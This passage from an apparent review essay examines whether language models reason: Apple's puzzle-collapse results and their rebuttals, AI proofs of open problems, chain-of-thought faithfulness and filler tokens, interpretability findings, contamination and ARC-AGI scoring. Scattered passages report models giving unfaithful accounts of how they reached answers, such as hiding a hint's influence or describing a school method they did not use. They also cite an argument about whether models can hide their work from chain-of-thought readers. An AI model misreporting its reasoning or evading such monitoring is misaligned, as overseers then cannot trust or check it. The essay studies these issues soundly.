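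When the prompt included the complete algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Following an algorithm should be much easier than discovering one, so the researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out exact steps.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also reports that Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. The paper suggests that examples of larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may seldom have seen any in training. This would fit the idea that models retrieve solutions, but River Crossing also offers more choices at each move, which may make it harder.

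### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, answered Apple's paper within days. Its clearest objection was that Apple had counted failures against the models on River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple's revised paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It replies that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and it is right that the impossible puzzles don't explain the failures with three to five pairs, where a solution exists.

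Lawsen also argued that models ran out of space or chose to stop. In one replication on social media, a model wrote that it would leave out the remaining moves to keep its answer short. A move takes about 10 tokens, so the 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 discs. Most models failed before nine discs. Lawsen accepts that they hadn't reached the limit, and suggests that they misjudged how much room they had. Apple replies that the first wrong move usually came early. With eight discs, it came at around move 40 of 255. A model that stops to save space should leave a correct but unfinished list, so the early errors count against Lawsen's explanation, at least for those runs.

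When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that they could produce the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that they could have worked it out themselves, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Apple's researchers deliberately excluded such tools to see whether a model could carry out the steps by itself.

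Lawsen's complaint about Blocks World was also fair. The prompt required the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find.

### Missing reasoning or accumulated slips

A model can have the correct method for a long puzzle and still fail because it occasionally makes a mistake in applying it. To move *n* discs in the Tower of Hanoi, you move the *n* − 1 smaller discs out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2ⁿ − 1, so ten discs need 1,023 moves.

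If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect run is *p* multiplied by itself once for every move:

P(perfect run) = p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

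Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves the puzzle 60% of the time at one size will solve it about 36% of the time with one more disc, 13% with two more and 2% with three more. On a graph of success rate against number of discs, this looks like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move hasn't changed.

But a constant rate of slips doesn't fit Apple's results very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on puzzles with five discs. If that means it solved 98% of them, it made an error about once in 1,500 moves and should have solved 85% of puzzles with eight discs. But at that size the solutions in its chain of thought were almost always wrong. A first error at around move 40 suggests an error rate of 2–3% per move, dozens of times higher. Something about the larger puzzles must have made each move harder. Perhaps the model lost track of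 the discs in a longer text, or made more mistakes because it wrote out less of its working.

Apple also tested whether the collapse came from unlucky random choices of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight discs when the randomness was turned off, and it did slightly better with the randomness on, solving 18% of the eight-disc puzzles and failing at nine discs. Unlucky choices therefore don't explain the collapse. However, turning off the randomness doesn't prevent errors that occur because the model's most probable token is wrong.

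Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a better way to tell slips from a missing skill. They gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt that showed only the current position. They could then ask for the same move several times and take the most common answer. This kind of voting removes slips but can make a systematic mistake more frequent. If a model gets a move wrong 8% of the time by chance, a majority of 11 votes will be wrong only about once in 12,000 moves. If it makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about three times out of four.

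In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors at most 8% of the time on any move, so voting works well. In Checker Jumping, models got most moves right nearly every time but were wrong more than half the time on a few "hard steps", which mostly differed between models. Voting raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 4% to 96% with 16 pieces of each colour, but left it at zero with 15, where the model had hard steps.

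Pushkin and Abbé then let the models look eight moves ahead and combined the predictions made from neighbouring positions. GPT-5.2 now solved every puzzle with 15 pieces and 80% of those with 17. With more context, it could do even the hard steps. The model had the strategy in its prompt and applied it correctly almost everywhere, but it repeated its errors in the same places. It is therefore misleading to say that such a model lacks the strategy or that its errors are random slips. It fails György and colleagues' standard, which requires correctness on every input, but it would meet a definition that requires only usually applying a rule.

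These experiments used GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, whereas Bubeck's claim that the problem has gone concerns GPT-5.5 and later models. The Quanta Magazine essay gives no figures for his claim, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results. No one seems to have published a replication on those models, but the closest results lend his claim some support. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at Blocks World, and their chains of thought grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan instead of getting shorter. Kambhampati describes the collapse as the model's "inference horizon", the limit on how many steps its training lets it follow. On that view, newer models would still collapse, but on larger puzzles. To test this, someone would have to keep adding discs until GPT-5.5 or a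 later model failed, and check whether its error rate per move rose before the failure.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems give the best protection against contamination because their solutions can't be in a model's training data, although the data may contain every technique a solution needs. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, offers some of the same protection because its organisers set new problems each year.

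In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, without a proof checker. According to Quanta Magazine, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who are often critical of AI, wrote that even very successful mathematicians might list such a medal on their CVs for the rest of their lives.

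In 2026 models went on to solve research problems. In May a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the written proof and a version in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, with its model Claude as the author. The problem is whether certain transformations of a space with infinitely many dimensions must each map some smaller part of the space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published in December 2026 by the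 blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that Claude found a counterexample, so the answer is no.

| Result | Date | Who or what produced it | Proof checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | None; people marked the answers |
| Unit distance problem | May 2026 | A general-purpose OpenAI model | None in the search, according to Bubeck |
| Local smoothing conjecture | October 2026 | OpenAI's models | Lean version made the day after the discovery |
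| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | A mathematician working with Claude | Proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean |
| Invariant subspace problem | December 2026 | An internal Anthropic model | A formal version passed several checkers |

A checker contributes to finding a proof if it rejects faulty steps during the search, as with AlphaProof Nexus, but not if it only confirms a finished proof. The Lean version of the local smoothing proof came a day after the proof itself, so the checker seems to have been used only at the end.

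The Riemann proof is so long that someone or something almost certainly found and fixed mistakes along the way. Even with only one error per million lines, a first draft of 17 million lines would be free of errors about once in 24 million attempts. In Apple's puzzles, the models had no outside help with finding and fixing mistakes. A model's collapse on a puzzle without tools therefore doesn't show how long a piece of work it could complete with a checker.

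If reasoning is defined by behaviour, these results show that AI systems can sometimes reason mathematically at research level. To calculate a success rate, we would also need to know how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. The results also don't show that a model is correct on every input. A checker can guarantee that the system accepts only valid proofs, but the model may still fail to find one.

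Process definitions are harder to apply. The proofs show that the models don't work like Block's machine, whose programmers had worked out all its replies in advance, because nobody had worked out these proofs before. Kambhampati's approximate retrieval is harder to rule out, since a new proof can combine techniques from many old ones, as mathematicians' proofs do. Anyone who says the models only recombine what they have read should explain what a proof would have to contain to count as more than recombination.

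Mirzadeh and colleagues, who doubted in 2024 that language models reason, defined logical reasoning as a process that uses logical steps to reach a novel goal. A proof of an open problem consists of logical steps and reaches a novel goal, but it meets their definition only if the model used those steps to find the result, rather than guessing the result and writing the steps afterwards. The chain of thought might help to determine which happened, if it reflects what the network really does. For the unit distance problem, however, OpenAI released only a summary of it, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

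## What written steps and internal analysis show about the process

A correct proof doesn't show how the model found it, so anyone who defines reasoning as a process needs other evidence. Researchers look for it in the model's chain of thought and in the numbers its layers compute.

Arguments about this evidence often conflate three claims: that the text does not faithfully report how the model gets its answer, that the text does not help produce the answer, and that the model does not reason. A pupil who does a sum in her head and then writes out the school method to please her teacher has still reasoned, even though her text neither reports how she got the answer nor helped her get it. Text can also help produce an answer without reporting anything. Kambhampati, in Quanta Magazine, compares a chain of thought to mumbling words to jog your memory, where it hardly matters what the words are.

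### Whether the text is a faithful report

One test is to slip a hint into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint but never mentions it, the chain of thought has left out something that decided the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks review several such experiments in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). In one, Chen and colleagues found that the rate at which reasoning models disclosed using a hint was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings.

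Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought.

Kambhampati's group tested a related question by training small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). Each model had about 380 million weights. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a log of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored it, and a correct route. Each trained model writes its own log before it gives a route, and a program checks whether every entry obeys the algorithm's rules.

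One model, trained on mazes without loops, found a correct route through 80% of new mazes of that kind, and 98% of those routes came with a valid log of the search. Another, trained on mazes that could contain loops, solved 56% of that kind, with a valid log in 81% of those cases. Reinforcement learning raised the second model's accuracy to 89%, but the share of correct routes with a valid log fell to 43%. A single wrong entry makes a log invalid, so the rest of it may be correct, and an invalid log could also be an accurate record of a muddled search. Still, the model was increasingly reaching the goal by some means other than the search it had written down.

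In other cases the written steps do track the computation. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3, a large open model, short chains of equations to solve. They read its internal values with a "logit lens", which shows which token the network would rank highest if it stopped at a given layer. When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down.

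### Whether the text does any work

Valmeekam and colleagues also shuffled the logs in the training data, so that each maze had its correct route but a log from a different maze. Models trained on this data learned to write logs unrelated to the maze they were given, and the small ones did about as well as models trained on the right logs. They repeated the experiment on 50,000 mazes with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights that had already been through ordinary pre-training. The table shows how many routes were correct. All the models in the table were trained on mazes without loops, made by one method.

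| Model | Training examples | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, from scratch | Routes only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Small, from scratch | Correct logs | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Small, from scratch | Swapped logs | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Routes only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct logs | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
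| Qwen3-8B | Swapped logs | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

In this experiment, the small models solved 10% of the mazes without a log and 83% with an irrelevant one. The written steps helped the models considerably despite their useless content, although people sometimes cite the experiment to show that written steps do nothing.

Valmeekam and colleagues consider the Qwen results largely consistent with this, but the results seem rather different to me. Irrelevant logs never helped Qwen compared with training on routes alone, while correct logs raised its accuracy on mazes with long corridors by 21 percentage points. Both kinds of log lowered its accuracy on cave-like mazes. Qwen's pre-training data may have included maze problems, which would explain why it needed so little help on the familiar kind. But where Qwen had room to improve, the content of the log sometimes affected its accuracy.

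Irrelevant text may help simply because it lets the network do more computation before it answers. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this idea in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing written steps with rows of dots. They trained a small model (34 million weights) from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when you add each column separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

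Twelve three-digit numbers form 220 possible triples. Models that answered immediately scored 66%, which is close to guessing, while models that had a row of dots before the answer scored 100%. The dots contain no information about the puzzle, so the extra computation must have made the difference. But the models learned to use the dots only because half of their training examples contained written steps that the network could carry out in parallel. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots.

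Some larger models have since learned to use filler tokens without special training. Brauer and colleagues report that dots and similar filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations from 31% to 61%, and raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights, from 18% to 36%. The benefit depends on the task. When DeepSeek had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Brauer and colleagues also cite Greenblatt's finding that Gemini 3 Pro, a closed reasoning model, improved from 18% to 34% on three-step questions when the prompt included 300 counting tokens.

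### How much single steps matter

Ordinary chains of thought contain real words and numbers, and some of their steps may matter more than others. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured this in eleven open models, with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion weights. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, cut the chain off right after it and asked for the final answer. They then checked how much this shifted the probability of the answer the model had originally given. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two shifts:

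score = ½ (|shift with earlier steps intact| + |shift with earlier steps changed|).

For example, if changing a step lowers the probability from 90% to 88% in one case and from 30% to 20% in the other, the score is ½ (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps left most of its accuracy intact, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

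The method probably makes too many steps look decorative. Suppose the first of ten steps sets up an equation. If you stop the model there, it can't give the final answer, whether or not the equation is right, so the probability barely changes even though the other nine steps depend on the equation. Deleting the equation from a finished chain may not affect the answer either, because the later steps already contain what followed from it.

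A training experiment gives better evidence that some steps are unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from a set of reasoning chains and trained a smaller Nemotron model on what remained. The model then wrote shorter chains and still scored 88% on MATH. They report 66% fewer tokens, but their figures show a drop from 732 tokens to 488, which is a cut of one third.

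### What written steps make possible

There is also a theoretical reason to expect written steps to contribute to the computation. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed number of layers, say 60. Filler such as a row of dots lets the network do more calculations in parallel, but no calculation can depend on a chain of earlier results more than 60 layers long. When the model chooses the token it writes, the result from the last layer goes back into the first layer. After *T* written tokens, the chain can be up to 60 × (*T* + 1) layers long, which is about 60,000 for 1,000 tokens.

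Pfau and colleagues describe this in terms of complexity theory. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that split into parts a computer can work on at the same time. Adding any practical number of dots doesn't let it solve problems outside this class, but a long enough chain of thought does. On standard assumptions, those problems include finding which of several cups hides a ball after a long series of swaps, and whether any route connects two points in a network.

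This theory concerns what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find. But if a model reliably solves long problems of this kind without tools, its text must carry intermediate results. That could be why the reasoning models in Apple's study did better on medium-difficulty puzzles than similar models that didn't write a long chain of thought, although the extra computation alone might also explain the difference.

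Written steps can carry a model's intermediate results even if people misread them. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens as a record of the state of a computation, and warns against interpreting them as an English explanation. For example, the word "therefore" might mark a logical step for a reader but have a quite different function in the network.

### The case against calling it thinking

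Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, go further. In this position paper, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, they urge researchers to stop treating the text as a window into how a model reaches its answer. Besides the maze results, they offer several arguments:

- The developers of DeepSeek's R1 made much of an "aha moment" in its chain of thought. When a person says "aha", something has just changed in their mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues see no such internal change in the model, only one more token for it to read.
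- Long text doesn't show hard thinking. A model trained on complex mazes solved only 5 of 100 trivial ones without walls, and often kept writing until it ran out of space.
- Readable text can come at a price. DeepSeek retrained an early version of R1, which mixed English and Chinese, to write more readable text, and its accuracy fell.
- The text creates false trust. In an experiment with people who couldn't check the answers themselves, seeing the steps or a summary of them made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

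They recommend checking the answer instead, ideally with an independent program. They also speculate that the text works like an addition to the prompt, making a correct answer more likely whether or not the text means anything to a person.

The argument about trust seems to me the strongest, because it holds even if the text is usually faithful. The one about "aha" is weaker, because the network may have detected a mistake before it produced that token. Someone would have to examine the internal values to find out.

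Kambhampati and colleagues concede that the tokens can have a meaning people understand, and say only that they don't have to. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't justify ignoring the text, because Qwen's results with correct logs and the damage from deleting high-scoring steps show that content can matter. Brauer and colleagues also cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that when a task can't be done without a chain of thought, models struggle to hide what they are doing from someone reading it, unless they get significant help. If so, the text should be more informative on problems too long for the network to solve in its layers alone than on easy ones.

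None of this settles whether the models reason. Kambhampati and colleagues say their main argument is about whether the written steps lead logically to the solution, which leaves open what the network does internally.

### Inside the network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. They traced how the features influenced one another, then altered the same features in the original model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

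When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin" without writing any steps. The researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that change, although they also found one operating alongside the two-step route.

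The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model ended the line with "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for a word of their choice, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. The model was selecting a final word in advance and writing a line to lead up to it, which is planning in a loose sense. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes similar circuits in other language models.

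To add 36 and 59, the model estimates that the sum is near 92, and separately looks up that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This explanation was unfaithful, and people's explanations of their own thinking are often unreliable too. But the model wrote it after answering, so it tells us little about chains of thought that come before an answer.

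The lookup is more general than a memorised sum. The same feature was also active when the model worked out the year of a journal's 36th volume from the year the journal was founded. But the method as a whole wouldn't extend easily to the 20-digit sums of our adding system, because the estimate has to be within about 5 of the right answer.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found planned words in only about half of the poems. The copy of the network they analysed also leaves out much of what the original does.

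In a more systematic study, *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a much smaller model, the size of 2019's GPT-2, on computer-generated school mathematics problems. Each problem described many quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, but only some were needed for the answer. The problems had far too many types of solution for a model of that size to memorise.

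The model almost never calculated a quantity it didn't need. To find out how, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal values. Before the model had written any of its solution, the probes predicted which quantities it would need with about 95% accuracy or more on ordinary test problems. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so this alone doesn't show that the model had a plan. But when the model did calculate something unnecessary, the probe had usually classified that quantity as needed beforehand, which suggests that the mistake was already in the plan.

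Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results at the positions of the dots in much larger models. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, one number appeared at the early dots, the other at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. The researchers also copied the internal values at the dots from one equation problem into another. This changed the model's answer 35% of the time, and 6% of the time the model gave the answer to the other problem.

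So a model can compute in several steps without showing them in its visible text. Whether this is reasoning depends on the definition. It fits Mondorf and Plank's definition, which requires only drawing conclusions from available information, but not the stricter one from Nwadike and colleagues, because a network with a fixed number of layers and dots can't keep computing until an intermediate result passes a test. Someone who thinks models work by approximate retrieval could say they simply retrieve several times in a row.

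| Evidence | Models | Is the text a faithful report? | Does the text do work? | Does the model reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze logs (Valmeekam and colleagues) | Small, from scratch; one open 8B model | Often not | Yes in the small models; mixed in the larger one | Doesn't say |
| Dots (Pfau and colleagues) | Very small, from scratch | Dots report nothing | Yes, by allowing more computation | Doesn't say |
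| Changed steps (Zhao and colleagues) | Open, small to very large | Only indirect evidence | Some steps do a lot, many do little | Doesn't say |
| Internal values (Brauer and colleagues) | Open, very large | Written steps matched; dots report nothing | Yes, even dots | Computes in several steps on simple tasks |
| Circuits (Lindsey and colleagues) | Closed, lightweight | Not when explaining a sum afterwards | Not tested here | Makes two-step inferences in some cases |
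| Probes (Ye and colleagues) | Small, from scratch | Not tested | Not tested | Works out what it needs before writing |

Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on the models that proved theorems in 2026. Internal analysis requires access to a model's weights, and according to the Quanta Magazine essay, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' raw chains of thought private.

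## How generalisation beyond the training data is tested

To find out whether a model can solve problems unlike those it trained on, a tester needs to know what it trained on. Developers of the leading models keep their training data secret, and the data are far too large for anyone to read. The data also include problems that developers write or generate themselves and never publish. Outsiders can therefore rarely show that a model hasn't seen a close copy of a test question, though they can sometimes show that it has seen the question itself.

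### Detecting contamination

A developer can search the training data for test questions, usually by looking for long runs of words that appear in both. This finds exact copies but misses translations, paraphrases and versions of the same problem with different numbers. Nobody outside the developer's company can do the search or check it.

Researchers without access to a model's training data have to look for indirect evidence that it included the test questions. Some benchmarks include a long random string, called a canary, in their files. A model that can complete the string was almost certainly trained on a text that contains it, because the string is too random to guess. A model that can't complete it may still have been trained on the questions, through a copy without the string.

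Testers can also look for contamination using the order of a benchmark's questions, because a model that trained on the benchmark's file may assign them a higher probability in their published order than in a random one. If a tester compares the published order with 99 random orders, an uncontaminated model has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the published order the highest probability. But the test needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and it misses questions that appeared separately in the training data.

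Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A drop suggests contamination, but the newer questions may simply be harder. Apple's researchers checked for this by looking at how people had done on the two AIME exams they compared.

A model's chain of thought sometimes suggests that it trained on material from the benchmark being used to test it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *ARC Prize 2025*. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured grids in which a number stands for each colour. Their prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours, yet the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC-AGI. It had probably trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material. That doesn't mean it had seen the secret test puzzles, and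 Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the exposure helped.

### Keeping a test new

The simplest protection is to keep the questions secret. But testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, therefore keeps a "semi-private" set for commercial models and a fully private one for contest entries that run offline.

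Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar questions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how this could work. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions with a program, trains the model on the successful chains of thought, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, the model may have trained on ones very similar to those in the secret test. The foundation believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not.

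Questions written after the training cutoff can't have been in the training data, but they may be rewordings of older questions, and they are only new until a model is trained on more recent data. A program that generates tasks can produce more than any model could memorise. However, all its tasks follow the same rules, so they aren't really new to a model that was trained on tasks from a similar program.

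Experimenters can know exactly what is new to a model only if they train it from scratch on data they have chosen. Such models are usually tiny, and a large one might behave differently.

### Two operations on strings of letters

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* is a study of this kind that uses strings of letters and two operations. "Replace" changes each letter to the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Move" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In each problem of the main experiment, the model has to apply two operations in a row, and it writes out its steps before the answer.

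The models got everything right when the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data. The table shows their results when the researchers left some pairs out of the training data.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Written steps correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move, move–replace, move–move | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
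| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move–replace | Replace–move | 0% | 100% |

The last two rows look odd because the order of the operations doesn't affect the answer. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. The models applied the operations in the order they knew, so they got the right answer even though their steps were wrong.

In the first two rows, the models began correctly and then went wrong. According to the paper, they treated the new pair as the most similar one they had seen. The training data made this mistake easy. In the first row, for example, "replace" came second whenever "move" came first, so a model could ignore the second instruction and still get every training problem right. György and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of shortcut.

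The researchers also tested operations that never appeared in training, and the models scored 0%. This result shows very little, because a model trained from scratch on letter strings can learn what an operation's label means only from examples. A person who had never seen "move" explained couldn't carry it out either.

The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch and fine-tuned two open models with 8 billion and 14 billion. But the small number of operations may matter more than the size of the models. When the training data contains only two operations and three of their four possible pairs, training does little to make a model learn that instructions combine freely. A model trained on much of the web has seen countless combinations of procedures,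 and ignoring half of an instruction would hurt its predictions far more. The experiment shows that a model can write flawless steps on familiar problems without having learned the general rule, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in leading models.

Another result in the paper makes the failure look less fundamental. When further training included the missing kind of problem, even as just 0.015% of the data, the models quickly learned to solve it. They may already have been close to learning the general rule, or they may need a few examples of every new kind of problem, which is the paper's view.

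### ARC-AGI

A better test for large models would require them to work out, from examples alone, rules that nobody has used before. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2019 as such a test. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a test of it should be impossible to prepare for.

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. A hidden rule, different for every task, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. The tasks require no language and only knowledge that small children have, for example that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. Tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the second version, combine several rules or steps. People take about 30 seconds on a task from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

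ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. To keep the games distinct, the designers treated two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

| Version | Human results | Early AI result | Best result by early December 2026 |
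|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two people scored 97% and 98% | 20% in the 2020 contest | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | At least two testers solved each task | 24% in the 2025 contest | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | At least two of ten testers completed each game | 0.5% at release | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard set-up |

The best scores for the first two versions come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Ten entries there share a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that version no longer separates the leading models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both ARC-AGI-3 scores and reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

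The foundation often says that people can solve 100% of the tasks, meaning that a few people solved each one. An average person would score lower. A game could enter the benchmark even if eight of its ten testers failed to finish it.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on efficiency. If a person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

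up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total. So a model that finished the first level of every such game with 3.7 times as many actions as a person, and finished nothing else, would score about 0.5%. That was the score of the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6. It could have learned the beginning of many games, or it could have learned almost nothing.

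For *h*, the foundation first used the second-best person's result on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation changed this after finding that one unlucky early choice could put the best possible score out of reach. It now uses roughly the median result among people who completed the level. This excludes people who gave up, so the human standard is higher than "median" suggests.

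Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within months. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1% (The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers an analysis of 160 of their games). ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

Systems also differ widely in cost. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 winner spent $0.20 per task, using a much smaller system than the commercial ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of tasks at $0.81 each. A scaffold from the company Poetiq, which has the model check and revise its solutions, raised this to 54% but cost $31 per task, about 38 times as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817. That is about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set. The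 human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### What a high score shows

Astra's two scores led to an argument about whether the ability comes from the model or the scaffold. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one move to the next. The other set-up, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had criticised the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

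The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposite side ("harness" is another word for scaffold). It notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result without the adapter. It also rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard set-up, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% without the adapter.

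But the headline is exaggerated, because the adapter contains no information about the games. It only keeps what the model has already worked out, and the human testers could remember their own thoughts too. Researchers at Duke University, by contrast, built their own strategies into a scaffold after studying three of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that with this scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one other game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers' strategies suited some games and were useless in others, whereas Astra with the adapter did well on nearly all of them.

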